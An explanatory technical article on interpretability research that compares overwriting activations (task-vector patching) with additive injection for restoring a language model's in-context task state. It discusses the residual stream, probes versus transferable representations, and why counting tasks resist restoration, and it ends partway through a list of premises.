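# Overwriting or adding activations to restore a language model's task state

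## What a task state is and what it means to restore one

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to perform a task after processing a few worked examples of it in the prompt. The examples do not change the model's weights, so their effect must lie in the activations, the vectors the model computes while running on that prompt. The task state is whatever in those activations makes the model perform the task.

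Since 2023, several research groups have tried to recreate a task state in a run whose prompt holds no examples by inserting a vector into that run. Some overwrite an activation with a vector from another run, which is also called activation patching. Others add a vector to the existing activation, which is called additive injection or steering. Both methods restore much of the lost accuracy on many simple tasks but fail on some harder ones. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason overwriting fails, which is that it may discard part of the state it is meant to restore. Whether this explanation can be right depends on where a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, stores the results of its earlier computation.

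### A task set by examples

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts that show a task through examples without naming it. If the task is antonyms, an example might be the line "Q: true" followed by the line "A: false". After several such pairs, the prompt gives a new word, such as "upper", and then "A:", and the model should continue with "lower". The paper writes such a prompt as $[(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N),x_q]$, where the pairs are the examples and $x_q$ is the query.

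Without the pairs, the prompt is just $[x_q]$, which is the zero-shot prompt. A lone word followed by "A:" could call for a translation, a definition or a synonym, and models mostly miss the intended answer. Todd and colleagues measured this on six tasks, using only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples. Zero-shot, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) got 5.5% of them right and Llama 2 (70 billion) got 8.2%. These models can produce the antonyms, but the zero-shot run lacks the task state.

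Todd and colleagues also used prompts with shuffled labels, which pair each example input with a random output. With these prompts, GPT-J scored 39.1% and Llama 2 scored 52.3%, far above zero-shot. The prompts still show the format and the kind of word that counts as an answer, and Todd and colleagues acknowledge that a model can guess some tasks even from wrong labels. A method that starts from shuffled labels therefore has less to restore, so its final accuracy is not directly comparable to one reached from a zero-shot prompt.

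### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a starting vector, the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J and 80 in the largest Llama 2. Each layer has two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small feed-forward network), and both of them add their output to the vector already at that position. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP there, then

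$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, unroll the recursion:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

So the activation at a middle layer is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers up to that point have added at that position. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later component writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few attention heads and MLP neurons do this. The equations omit layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component takes it as input. For a fixed input, this is roughly a change of scale. Omitting it does no harm when tracking contributions,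 but it matters more when choosing the length of a vector to add.

The MLP works on each position separately, and only attention carries information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data flow through language-model applications, builds its theory on this fact. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information along the sequence. In the Gemma 3 models that Li and colleagues used, some layers have only local attention, which reaches no further back than a fixed window.

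An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position $i$ a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. (This query has nothing to do with the query word $x_q$ at the end of the prompt.) To update position $t$, the head takes the dot product of $q_t$ with the keys of position $t$ and all positions before it, and a softmax turns the results into weights $A_{t,i}$ that sum to one. The head then adds

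$$W_O \sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}\, v_i$$

to the stream at $t$, where $W_O$ is a learned matrix. Keys determine how much a position contributes, and values determine what it contributes.

Since no position can attend to a later one, the keys and values of the examples are the same whatever query follows them. Software for running language models therefore stores the keys and values of processed tokens at each layer and reuses them for each new token. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) tested whether these stored keys and values can fully replace the text. Pustovit computed them once for a set of paragraphs, loaded them in place of the text, and compared the model's answers with those it gave when the paragraphs were in the prompt. The outputs were identical on all 500 questions for Qwen3-8B and all 200 for Llama-3.1-8B, provided that the formatting was the same.

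The result follows from the architecture, and it holds for examples of a task as well as for paragraphs of fact. At every layer, the query's tokens can get information from the examples only through the examples' stored keys and values. Copying all of these keys and values, with their positions intact, would restore the task state exactly, but it would teach us nothing about that state because it amounts to putting the examples back into the prompt. The research question is whether copying much less would also work, such as one vector at one position and one layer.

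### Source runs and receiving runs

This kind of experiment has two forward passes. In the source run, the model processes a prompt with examples, and the experimenter records an activation or computes a vector from several activations. In the receiving run, the model processes a prompt without valid examples. The experimenter inserts the vector at a chosen layer and position, and the remaining layers compute as usual.

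Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, introduced the setup that most later work follows. Their prompts have the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and they take the vector from the last token, the final arrow, at a middle layer. By that layer, attention could have moved information to the arrow from both the examples and the query, so the vector might carry the answer "Yellow" along with the task. Hendel and colleagues therefore ended the source prompt with an unrelated dummy query, "Plum", and used "Corn" as the query in the receiving run. They call the resulting vector a task vector.

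With $\theta$ for a recorded activation, $v$ for a vector to be added and $\alpha$ for a scaling factor, the two operations at layer $\ell$ of the receiving run are

$$\text{overwriting: } h_\ell \leftarrow \theta \qquad\qquad \text{additive injection: } h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v .$$

Researchers usually measure restoration by recovered accuracy, which is the accuracy after the intervention divided by the accuracy with the examples in the prompt. A high recovered accuracy shows that the vector made the model perform the task, but not whether it restored the state from the source run, because the receiving run can produce the right antonym through different internal computations.

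### Decodable and transferable representations

The claim that a model "represents the task" at some token can mean two things. The first is that an observer can identify the task from the activation. Researchers test this with a linear decoder, or probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations labelled by task and then used to label new ones. The second is that moving the activation into another run makes the model perform the task. Li and colleagues call the second kind of representation transferrable, and their main finding is that the two properties occur at different places in the prompt.

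They trained decoders to identify which of 14 simple tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and counting, a prompt demonstrated. Each decoder used the residual stream of a Gemma 3 model with 4, 12 or 27 billion parameters, at one layer and one token. They focused on the format tokens that recur in every example whatever the task: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the last colon before the answer. Once the prompt contained one complete example, the decoders had almost perfect accuracy at all of these tokens, compared with about 7% for guessing.

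The tasks differ in vocabulary, with country names in one and fruits in another, and Li and colleagues granted that this may help a decoder tell them apart. Accuracy remained high when they repeated the analysis on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as choosing the first of five words or reversing the list.

In the transfer test, Li and colleagues replaced the activation of each format token in a zero-shot prompt with that of the same token in a prompt with examples, searching for the best layer for each token. The transfer worked at the last colon, but the other tokens gave near-zero accuracy in most tasks. Li and colleagues attributed the few partial successes at those tokens to tasks where the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the input, such as repeating the first word of a list. They call the transferable representation "just-in-time" because it appears at the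 token where the model is about to produce an answer.

The negative half of this result has a weakness. An activation written into "Q" can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to "Q", so a failure there may be due to the position and not the vector. Li and colleagues checked this by writing activations from the other format tokens into the last colon. In some tasks this restored part of the accuracy, most notably with the colon that follows "Q". The two kinds of representation are therefore less sharply separated than the headline result suggests, although the last colon is still by far the best source.

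The two kinds also overlap within the last colon. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the other format tokens of the 27-billion-parameter model and applied them to the last colon. The classifiers identified the task every time when it had a single output, and in 75% to 81% of cases for the list operations, where chance was a few per cent. The directions the classifiers relied on only partly matched the directions along which the transferable activations vary most. A classifier trained on "Q" can therefore identify the task at the last colon while missing much of what makes that activation effective.

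Researchers have long worried that the information a probe can decode from a model's activations may differ from the information that affects its output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed studies that removed a decodable property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations and found that performance did not always drop much. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, middle-layer activations at the objects influenced the predicted count although a probe could barely read the count from them, while final-layer activations showed the reverse.

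In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied in-context learning in Llama-3.2-3B. Their decoder identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the examples, yet overwriting that activation never made the model switch tasks, at any of the 28 layers. The experiment was small, with ten test inputs per pair of tasks, and it differed from the others in two ways. The receiving prompt contained a full set of examples of a competing task, which the overwrite left almost untouched, and Cheng and Zhang did not try the last token of the prompt, where Hendel and colleagues had succeeded. The experiment does confirm that a decoder can identify the task perfectly from a token's activation even when moving that activation alone has no effect.

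Decoding alone is therefore not enough to judge a restoration. If a decoder finds the antonym task in the receiving run after an intervention, the intervention has restored the task label, but it may not have restored the model's capacity to produce antonyms.

### The hypothesis about lost state

Task vectors from the last colon worked well in 12 of the 14 simple tasks on Gemma 3. The other two were counting tasks, in which the model has to answer, for example, that two of the words in "snake, gold, indigo" are colours. The models became much better at counting when the prompt had more examples, but the task vectors did not. Even a vector from a prompt with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the same model had with those examples in its prompt.

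Li and colleagues considered several explanations. Counting may require the model to track intermediate results, a process it may never condense into a single token. The vector may contain the necessary information but fail to start the process in another run. Or the work may be spread over many layers, in which case an experimenter would have to intervene at several of them. They also raised the possibility that, through overwriting at intermediate layers, "the models have lost task state information formed in earlier layers", but ran no experiment to isolate it. It is unclear from the wording which run's earlier layers they meant, and in a zero-shot receiving run those layers had no examples from which to form a task state.

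If the loss is real, additive injection should avoid it, because it leaves the earlier sum in place. Li and colleagues cited their own trial of function vectors, which Todd and colleagues build by summing the average outputs of selected attention heads and then add to the residual stream. The hard tasks remained hard in that trial, but two things weaken this evidence against the hypothesis. The result rests on Qwen3 models, since function vectors restored nothing on Gemma 3, and a function vector differs from a task vector in content as well as in how it is injected. A fair test of whether overwriting loses something that adding preserves would have to keep the vector's content the same and change only the operation.

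## Overwriting a token's activation with a task vector

Hendel and colleagues developed the overwriting method to test an idea about how in-context learning works. They suspected that it has two stages. In the first, the model turns the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and in the second it applies $\theta$ to the query $x$ without going back to the examples. With $T$ for the whole transformer, $\mathcal{A}$ for the first stage and $f$ for the second, the hypothesis is

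$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S)).$$

They proposed that the first $L$ layers assemble the task at the last token of the prompt, and the remaining layers use it to produce the answer. An ordinary run cannot show that these two stages are separate. The early layers can attend to the query, so $\theta$ may depend on it, and the late layers can attend to the examples, so the answer may depend on them directly. The method therefore uses two runs, one without the real query and one without the examples.

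### The procedure

1. Write a source prompt that has examples of the task and ends in a dummy query: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model on it and record the activation of the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector $\theta$.
3. Start a receiving run on the real query alone: "Corn →".
4. After layer $L$, replace the arrow's activation with $\theta$ and leave the activations of "Corn" as they are.
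5. Let the remaining layers run and take the model's prediction at the arrow as its answer.

In the layers above $L$, the arrow can still attend to "Corn", so the model can combine the real query with whatever task information $\theta$ holds. The examples can influence the answer only through $\theta$. Hendel and colleagues point out that the last token of the receiving prompt does not have to be an arrow, because the overwrite replaces its activation.

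If the source prompt ended in "Corn", the correct answer, "Yellow", could leak into $\theta$. With the dummy query, a leaked answer would be "Purple" and count as an error.

Blocking attention to the query in the source run would be a more direct way to keep it out of $\theta$. Hendel and colleagues tried this and found that it "led to poor performance", but they gave no figures or explanation. One plausible reason is that attention weights must sum to one, so heads that would normally attend to the query must attend to something else. They may then write vectors to the arrow that the later layers never received in training.

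The vector may still contain information about the dummy query, such as "Plum". To see how much this matters, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each time with different examples and a different dummy. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and each task formed its own cluster in a two-dimensional projection. The task therefore accounts for more of the variation than the dummy does, although the dummy may still contribute.

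Several later studies reduced these traces by averaging. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, averaged the last token's activation over 100 prompts, each with 60 examples and its own query. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) and *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also used averages. Averaging mostly cancels out what is specific to one query but keeps what all the prompts share, including their format and the general kind of answer.

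### Results on 18 tasks

Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks of four kinds: simple operations on letters and lists, translation, grammar (including antonyms), and factual knowledge such as the capital of a country. Every answer was a single token, so the vector only had to influence one prediction. The seven models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Other groups have since tried the method on newer models.

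Each model did each task in three conditions: with examples in the prompt, with only the query, and with the query plus the task vector. The vector preserved about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with examples. Without examples or the vector, they reached only 10 to 20%. For LLaMA 13B, accuracy averaged across tasks was 87% with examples, 79% with the vector and 15% with neither.

These averages hide large differences between tasks and models, as a few of the individual results show:

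| Model and task | Query alone | With task vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, next letter of the alphabet | 16% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-J, uppercase to lowercase | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 96% | 98% | 100% |

The vector brought Pythia 2.8B to 100% on the lowercase task, so a poor result on another model is weak evidence that the task is hard to restore in general.

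LLaMA 30B's result on lists shows a weakness of recovered accuracy as a measure. Recovered accuracy is 98% there, but the model hardly needed the examples in the first place. It helps to look also at the share of the gap that the vector closed:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with vector} - \text{accuracy of query alone}}{\text{accuracy with examples} - \text{accuracy of query alone}}.$$

This gives 50% for the list task, though the gap is only four percentage points. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, likewise divides the effect of a patch by the original difference between its two runs. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a task vector as formed if performance with it comes close to performance with examples and exceeds performance without them. The choice of measure makes little difference to LLaMA 13B's averages, which are 91% for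 recovered accuracy and 90% for the share of the gap.

On the next-letter task, GPT-J and Pythia 12B both did better with the vector than with the examples. Pythia 12B scored 96% with the vector and 76% with the examples. In these cases, the patched run cannot have reproduced what the model does with the examples in its prompt.

### Examples of one task, vector of another

The main experiment does not fully support the argument for two stages. The receiving prompt had no examples, so the later layers could not have used them even if they normally do. Hendel and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they gave the model a prompt with examples of task A and replaced an activation with the vector of a conflicting task B. If the later layers normally take the task from the examples, the model should continue with task A.

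| Task A, shown in the examples | Task B, source of the vector | Accuracy on A without the vector | Accuracy on B with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly switched to task B, although its later layers could still attend to the examples of task A. Hendel and colleagues concluded that in those layers the model relies mainly on the vector and makes little use of the examples. They tested only three pairs of tasks. They also reported accuracy only on task B, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors were answers to task A.

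Patching gave weaker results in a harder test, where the prompt already specified a different task. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, gave the model Idefics2 an image and a prompt for one task, then patched in a vector extracted from an instruction for another. They tested four kinds of conflict, including questions about the image, output formats and requests for invented names. The patched model attempted the new task in 36 to 65% of its answers, depending on the kind of conflict, and in fewer than 60% for three of the four kinds. Putting the new instruction in the system prompt instead had less effect, with a range of 6 to 49%. A language model judged only whether each answer attempted the new task, not whether the answer was correct.

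### Why a middle layer works best

The architecture determines the outcome at both ends of the model. Before the first layer, the arrow's activation is just its embedding, which is the same in both runs if it contains no information about position. Overwriting it therefore changes nothing, and accuracy stays at its level without examples. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the arrow's activation alone, so overwriting it makes the receiving run produce the source run's answer to the dummy query.

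Useful layers must therefore lie in between. If $L$ is too early, attention has not yet brought the task from the examples to the last token. If $L$ is too late, the model has already applied the task to "Plum", and the vector carries "Purple". A late overwrite also leaves few layers for processing the real query.

Hendel and colleagues measured accuracy for different choices of $L$ and found that it peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all their models, although LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and LLaMA 30B has 60. They did not explain the peak. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* also describes the effect as strongest in the middle layers and weaker in earlier and later ones.

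Luo and colleagues provided some evidence for the explanation above. They gave Idefics2 examples of a task and examined the last token at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate activation to see which words score highest. On the task of naming capitals, the top result was a token that stands for the colon in the prompt in the early layers, words like "headquarters" in the middle layers, and names of cities in the late layers. The early layers made up roughly the first half of the model, the middle layers the next 40% and the late layers the last 10%. Patching with vectors from the middle layers also gave the best accuracy.

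The exact proportions come from a single model and may not hold for others. The logit lens also misses task information that does not resemble any word. In LLaMA 13B, Hendel and colleagues found "English" and "translate" among the top words for the vector of the French-to-English task. In Pythia 12B, the same task's vector gave mostly function words and single letters, but it raised accuracy from 14% to 68%. The patching results are therefore a better guide than the logit lens to where a usable task vector exists.

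### Searching for the layer

Xiong and colleagues spell out the search. For each layer $\ell$, they computed the average vector $v(\ell)$ and wrote it into that layer in 100 runs, each on a different query without examples. They then chose the layer with the highest accuracy:

$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \mathrm{acc}_{\ell}.$$

In Llama-3 8B, this was layer 14 for a set of copying and addition tasks and layer 19 for translating numbers into other languages. Using one layer for all tasks may therefore disadvantage some of them. Luo and colleagues nevertheless chose a single layer per model, the one with the best average over their tasks. For each task, they used 30 samples for validation and 100 others for the final test.

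For each task, Li and colleagues chose a layer using 50 development queries and eight-example prompts, then measured accuracy on the remaining queries. Using separate queries matters because the highest of many noisy measurements usually overestimates the true accuracy. With 50 queries and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about six percentage points, so the choice between neighbouring layers can easily come down to chance. Choosing a separate layer for each number of examples made little difference on the subset of tasks where they tried it.

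To save computation, they tested every third layer of the two smaller Gemma 3 models and every sixth layer of the largest. A search this coarse can miss a narrow peak, which may explain some of the failures on the counting tasks, though this is unproven. Searching every layer would take little extra computation and could rule this out.

If the wrong answers are often correct for the dummy query, the layer is probably too late. If the model answers as it would have without the vector, the layer may be too early. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the outputs from every layer in the search are worth keeping.

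### Patching to locate and patching to restore

Researchers more often overwrite activations to find out which parts of a model are responsible for a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual design, in which two prompts differ in one respect, for example "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter writes activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, one at a time, and checks which of them move the answer from Rome towards Paris. This identifies activations that carry the difference between the prompts, here the landmark, but not the components that make the model name a city at all, because those behave the same way in both runs.

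Applied to in-context learning, this design compares a clean prompt, "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", with a corrupted one that has the wrong colours in its examples. Both end in the same query, which makes the overwrite a matched patch. If overwriting the activation at the last arrow restores "Yellow", the clean activation may have carried either the task or the word "Yellow" itself, and a patch after the last layer succeeds in either case. Both findings help trace how information moves through the model, but the second is of little use for restoring a task on new queries, because the clean run had already computed the answer.

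Success with a dummy query shows that the vector works for queries that the source run never processed. But the two prompts differ in length, format and query as well as in the task, so part of the gain may come from information about the format or the kind of answer. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this information from that of the task itself.

In both designs, a positive result shows that the activation was sufficient to produce the behaviour in the receiving run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, also limits this conclusion to the context of the target prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda test whether the activation is also necessary by patching in the opposite direction. For a task state, this would mean copying the last token's activation from a run without examples into a run with them. If the model still performs the task, it has another way of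 doing so.

Restoring an activation and disrupting it can suggest different conclusions about its role in a task. If the task needs information at two places at once, restoring only one has no effect, while disrupting either destroys the behaviour. If either place is sufficient by itself, restoring one restores the behaviour and disrupting one has no effect. So when an overwrite fails, as in the counting tasks, the last token may still hold a necessary part of the task state.

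A successful overwrite also doesn't show where the model inferred the task, because an activation taken from a middle layer of the source run already reflects everything the earlier layers did with the examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Weight Patching* that components which seem important in patching experiments may only collect or amplify signals from earlier components.

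Recovered accuracy also does not show that the model uses such a vector in an ordinary run. Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 examples in text and then an image as the query. It averaged 18% over six tasks with the examples in the prompt, and 51% with a task vector from the same kind of text examples. The examples had produced a vector that could make the model perform the task, but the model failed to apply it to the image until the experimenters wrote it into the right place. Hendel and colleagues concluded that in-context learning works by compressing the examples into a single task vector. Their test with conflicting tasks supports this for the tasks they tried, but the recovered accuracy alone would not.

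*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking that a patch restores the behaviour, that removing the component destroys it, and that the effect carries over to held-out prompts. It also recommends control patches with unrelated states. For a task vector, a good control is the vector for another task with the same format and kind of answer. If this control raises accuracy on the first task nearly as much as the original vector does, most of the gain is not specific to that task.

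The size of the change is also a concern. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. This distance is small when the prompts differ by a single word. It is likely to be larger with a task vector, which comes from a prompt with several examples and replaces an activation from a prompt with no examples and a different query.

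## What an overwrite erases and what it leaves in place

Simple algebra gives the size of the change that an overwrite makes. Let $h$ be the activation at the last token of the receiving run after layer $L$, and let $s$ be the source run's activation that replaces it. The new activation is

$$h' = s = h + (s - h).$$

Overwriting is therefore the same as adding the source activation $s$ and subtracting the receiving run's entire activation $h$. Steering usually adds one fixed vector to every receiving run, but $s-h$ differs from prompt to prompt because it cancels the activation each prompt produced.

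The residual stream is a sum, so the difference splits into parts. Write $e$ for the embedding and $c_k$ for what layer $k$'s attention and MLP together add at this token, with a superscript for the run:

$$s - h = (e^{s} - e^{h}) + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(c_k^{s} - c_k^{h}\right).$$

If both prompts end in an arrow, the embeddings are equal and the first term is zero, leaving only the sum, at least in models like LLaMA that keep positional information out of the embedding. The overwrite then removes everything the first $L$ layers wrote at the arrow in the receiving run, which may include information about the query, partial results and a guess at the task. Adding $s$ restores some of this, because the source run wrote it too. For example, both runs may have encoded that a short answer comes next. A matched patch also restores information about the real query, because its source run had the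 same query.

When $s$ is computed with a dummy query, the overwrite removes all information about the real query from the overwritten token. Every receiving run gets the same $s$, so the arrow has the same activation after layer $L$ whether the query is "Corn" or "Tomato". If the model answers the two queries differently, the difference must come from attention in the layers above $L$. This result is derived from the setup, so it holds for any transformer and any task.

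### What the overwrite does not touch

All the tokens before the arrow keep their activations at every layer, including the layers above $L$, because no position can attend to a later one. The arrow's own keys and values for layers 1 to $L$ also still come from its old activations, because each layer computes its keys and values from the previous layer's activations, as the attention equations in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) show.

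| Part of the receiving run | After the overwrite |
|---|---|
| Query tokens, all layers | Unchanged |
| Last token, activation after layer $L$ | Replaced by $s$ |
| Last token, keys and values of layers 1 to $L$ | Unchanged, but only later tokens can attend to them |
| Last token, keys and values above layer $L$ | Computed from activations that start from $s$ |

The old keys and values don't affect the first token of the answer, because the model predicts that token from the arrow, and above $L$ the arrow can attend only to keys and values of those higher layers. The old ones can affect later tokens, because each new token attends to an arrow without the task state in its first $L$ layers and to an arrow with it only above $L$.

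This might explain why a restored task sometimes fades. When Li and colleagues tried task vectors on longer answers, accuracy often fell from one output to the next, and when prompts chained different subtasks, the vector supported only the first. But the vector supported the whole answer on some tasks that repeated one operation or rearranged a list, so the old keys and values are not always an obstacle.

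Information already copied from a position to other tokens also survives an overwrite at that position. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studied prompts to write a sentence with a given number of words. The experimenters replaced the activation of the token that names the unit of length, one layer at a time, with one from a prompt for a shorter sentence. The model last used the length information at that token at layer 18. Later tokens had presumably received it by then, so erasing it above that layer would have no effect.

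An experimenter can also erase less by overwriting only one component's output. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) did this in small transformers that predict the next state of a sequence and have to infer the transition probabilities from context. The experiment replaced the output of one attention layer, which carries the task, with that layer's output on another sequence. It left the rest of the residual stream in place, including the information about the current state. The natural comparison was therefore a predictor that combines the other sequence's task with the original sequence's current state. A full overwrite with a dummy query doesn't create this combination immediately, so the later layers have to produce it.

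### An example with three coordinates

Suppose the task is to count the colours in a list, and the activation at the last token has three independent coordinates, for the task, the query and a partial count. The receiving run has the list "snake, gold, indigo" and no examples. The source run has examples of the counting task and ends in a dummy list without colours. The numbers are invented:

$$h = (0,\,5,\,2), \qquad s = (4,\,1,\,0), \qquad s-h = (4,\,-4,\,-2), \qquad h' = (4,\,1,\,0).$$

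The overwrite restores the task, but it also replaces the query coordinate and the count with the dummy list's values. If the later layers only turned the count into a word, the model would answer "zero". To produce "two", they have to retrieve the real list and count again. Adding $(4,0,0)$ instead would have kept the query coordinate at 5 and the count at 2.

Real activations have no labelled coordinates. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested how well a sum of separate parts can describe them. They approximated the activations for sentences of one fixed form, such as "the actor will see the chef", by adding parts for the subject, the verb and the object. This sum accounted for over 90% of the variance in three embedding models, and at least 60% in three language models. It is thus a fair first approximation for such sentences, but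 it can leave a good deal of the variance unexplained.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models how many identical items a sequence contained. In six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, a linear readout recovered the count from the last prompt token at every depth they examined. Yet moving the activation along the readout direction almost never changed the answer. Replacing the whole final-layer activation with one from another prompt carried over the first token of that prompt's answer, even after they restored the component along the readout direction to its old value. An observer may therefore find a partial count at the last token that the later layers do not use, and erasing it would do no harm.

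### When the query reaches the last token

After the overwrite, the last token can still obtain the query through attention. The heads above layer $L$ compute the last token's query vectors from activations that start from $s$, so the task that $s$ carries can influence which tokens and features they select.

Hendel and colleagues supplied strong evidence that the erased query information is mostly replaceable on simple tasks, although they did not measure attention. Their task vectors preserved most of the accuracy, even though the activation written over the arrow token contained nothing about the real query. Nearly all of those correct answers must therefore have depended on query information that arrived above layer $L$.

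There may also have been little of it to erase. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied the logit lens to the last token of prompts that give one example and then ask for a country's capital. In the first several layers, neither the country nor the capital ranked high. Then the country ranked first, until an MLP output about two-thirds of the way through the model replaced it with the capital. In one run of GPT-2 Medium, "Poland" ranked first at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. Most of the models they tested showed a similar sequence, and the largest model had 176 billion parameters.

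The same work shows why a late overwrite is harmful. Merullo and colleagues took the MLP outputs that turn a country into its capital and inserted them into prompts that gave no hint of the task, such as a repeated string of random words ending in "China". The correct capital rose from about tenth to third place on average and came first in 21% of cases. The inserted outputs act on whichever country the residual stream holds at that position. If an overwrite has just put a dummy country there, they will tend to produce the dummy's capital.

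The logit lens shows the query only once it resembles an output word, and the information may have arrived earlier in another form. Blocking attention is a more direct test, since it shows in which layers the last token needs a connection to the query:

- *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) used it on questions with a supporting context. Information from the question reached the last token first, and the last token then extracted the answer from the context.
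- *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) blocked the last token's access to the subject of a factual question. In GPT-2 and in the state-space models Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, this clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer when the block fell in late-intermediate layers.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the order of the stages of in-context learning in Qwen3-4B on prompts that pair sentences with labels. Attention heads write task information into the label tokens in the middle layers, and a code for the query appears at the final arrow in later stages. An overwrite before that code appears would erase little query information.

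Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured how many layers the query tokens remain useful for. They asked three 32-layer models for the capital of Italy and replaced the activation of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came early enough and "Rome" if it came in the top third of the layers. The experiment shows by which layer the information has left the country's own position. It may reach the last token later, because the tokens in between can hold a copy. If an overwrite removes the query from the last token after the model has stopped attending to the query tokens, the model may be unable to retrieve it. An overwrite at layer 14, the best layer for some tasks in Llama-3 8B, would leave about seven layers for retrieving the query, if the timing carries over to this model.

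The timing also depends on the task. With one- and two-step sums in Llemma-7B, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz could replace the earlier tokens' activations with noise without lowering accuracy only in the top 10% of layers. Switching off attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance, whichever layer they started from. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found similar variation in pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They repaired damaged prompts by patching in clean activations one position at a time. In early layers, patching the damaged positions had the most effect. In later layers, the effect moved to other positions and finally to the last token. The depth of this crossover differed between tasks.

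### Running out of layers

After an overwrite at layer $L$, a model with $N$ layers has $N-L$ left. If a computation needs $m$ layers, each using the previous one's result, the model can restart it after the overwrite only if $m \le N-L$. In an ordinary run with examples, some of those steps may happen below layer $L$. The overwrite with a dummy query removes their results from the last token, and the remaining layers may be too few to repeat them.

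Two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where a certain painter was born, offer some evidence for such a limit. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) argued that models fail on these questions when they resolve the first step so late that too few layers remain for the second. Part of its evidence is that models corrected some wrong answers after back-patching, which copies an activation from a deep layer into a shallower one so that the model processes it again.

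*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) accepts that back-patching helps but disputes the explanation. It argues that the shallow layers recall the relevant facts weakly and that the deeper activation strengthens that recall. If so, the improvement does not show that the model had too few layers. None of these works applies the back-patching test to task vectors.

*Patchscopes* (2024) points to a related timing problem. On two-step questions in Vicuna 13B, the experimenters wrote a representation of the first step's result into the part of the prompt that needed it. This worked best at layers 6 to 16. They suggested that later writes failed because the model had already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position. Many layers remained above layer 16, but the ones that would have used the new information had already run. The inequality is therefore necessary but not sufficient,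 because if the attention head that fetches list items is below $L$, it won't run again after the write, however many layers remain.

For the counting tasks of Li and colleagues, a shortage of layers is a possible explanation but not an obvious one. Their lists had three words. Suppose a head gave each word a weight of one third, and its values contained a feature $f_i$ that is 1 for a colour and 0 for anything else. It would add

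$$\tfrac{1}{3}(f_1+f_2+f_3),$$

which is a third of the count, and an MLP could turn that into a number word. In principle this takes one or two layers. Whether Gemma 3 has such a head above the layer of the overwrite is an empirical matter.

### The loss argument, premise by premise

Li and colleagues suggested in one sentence that overwriting may lose task state formed in earlier layers. Spelled out for the receiving run, the argument needs four premises:

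1. By layer $L$, the last token of the receiving run holds information that the task needs.
2. The overwrite removes this information.
3. The source activation does not contain a substitute.
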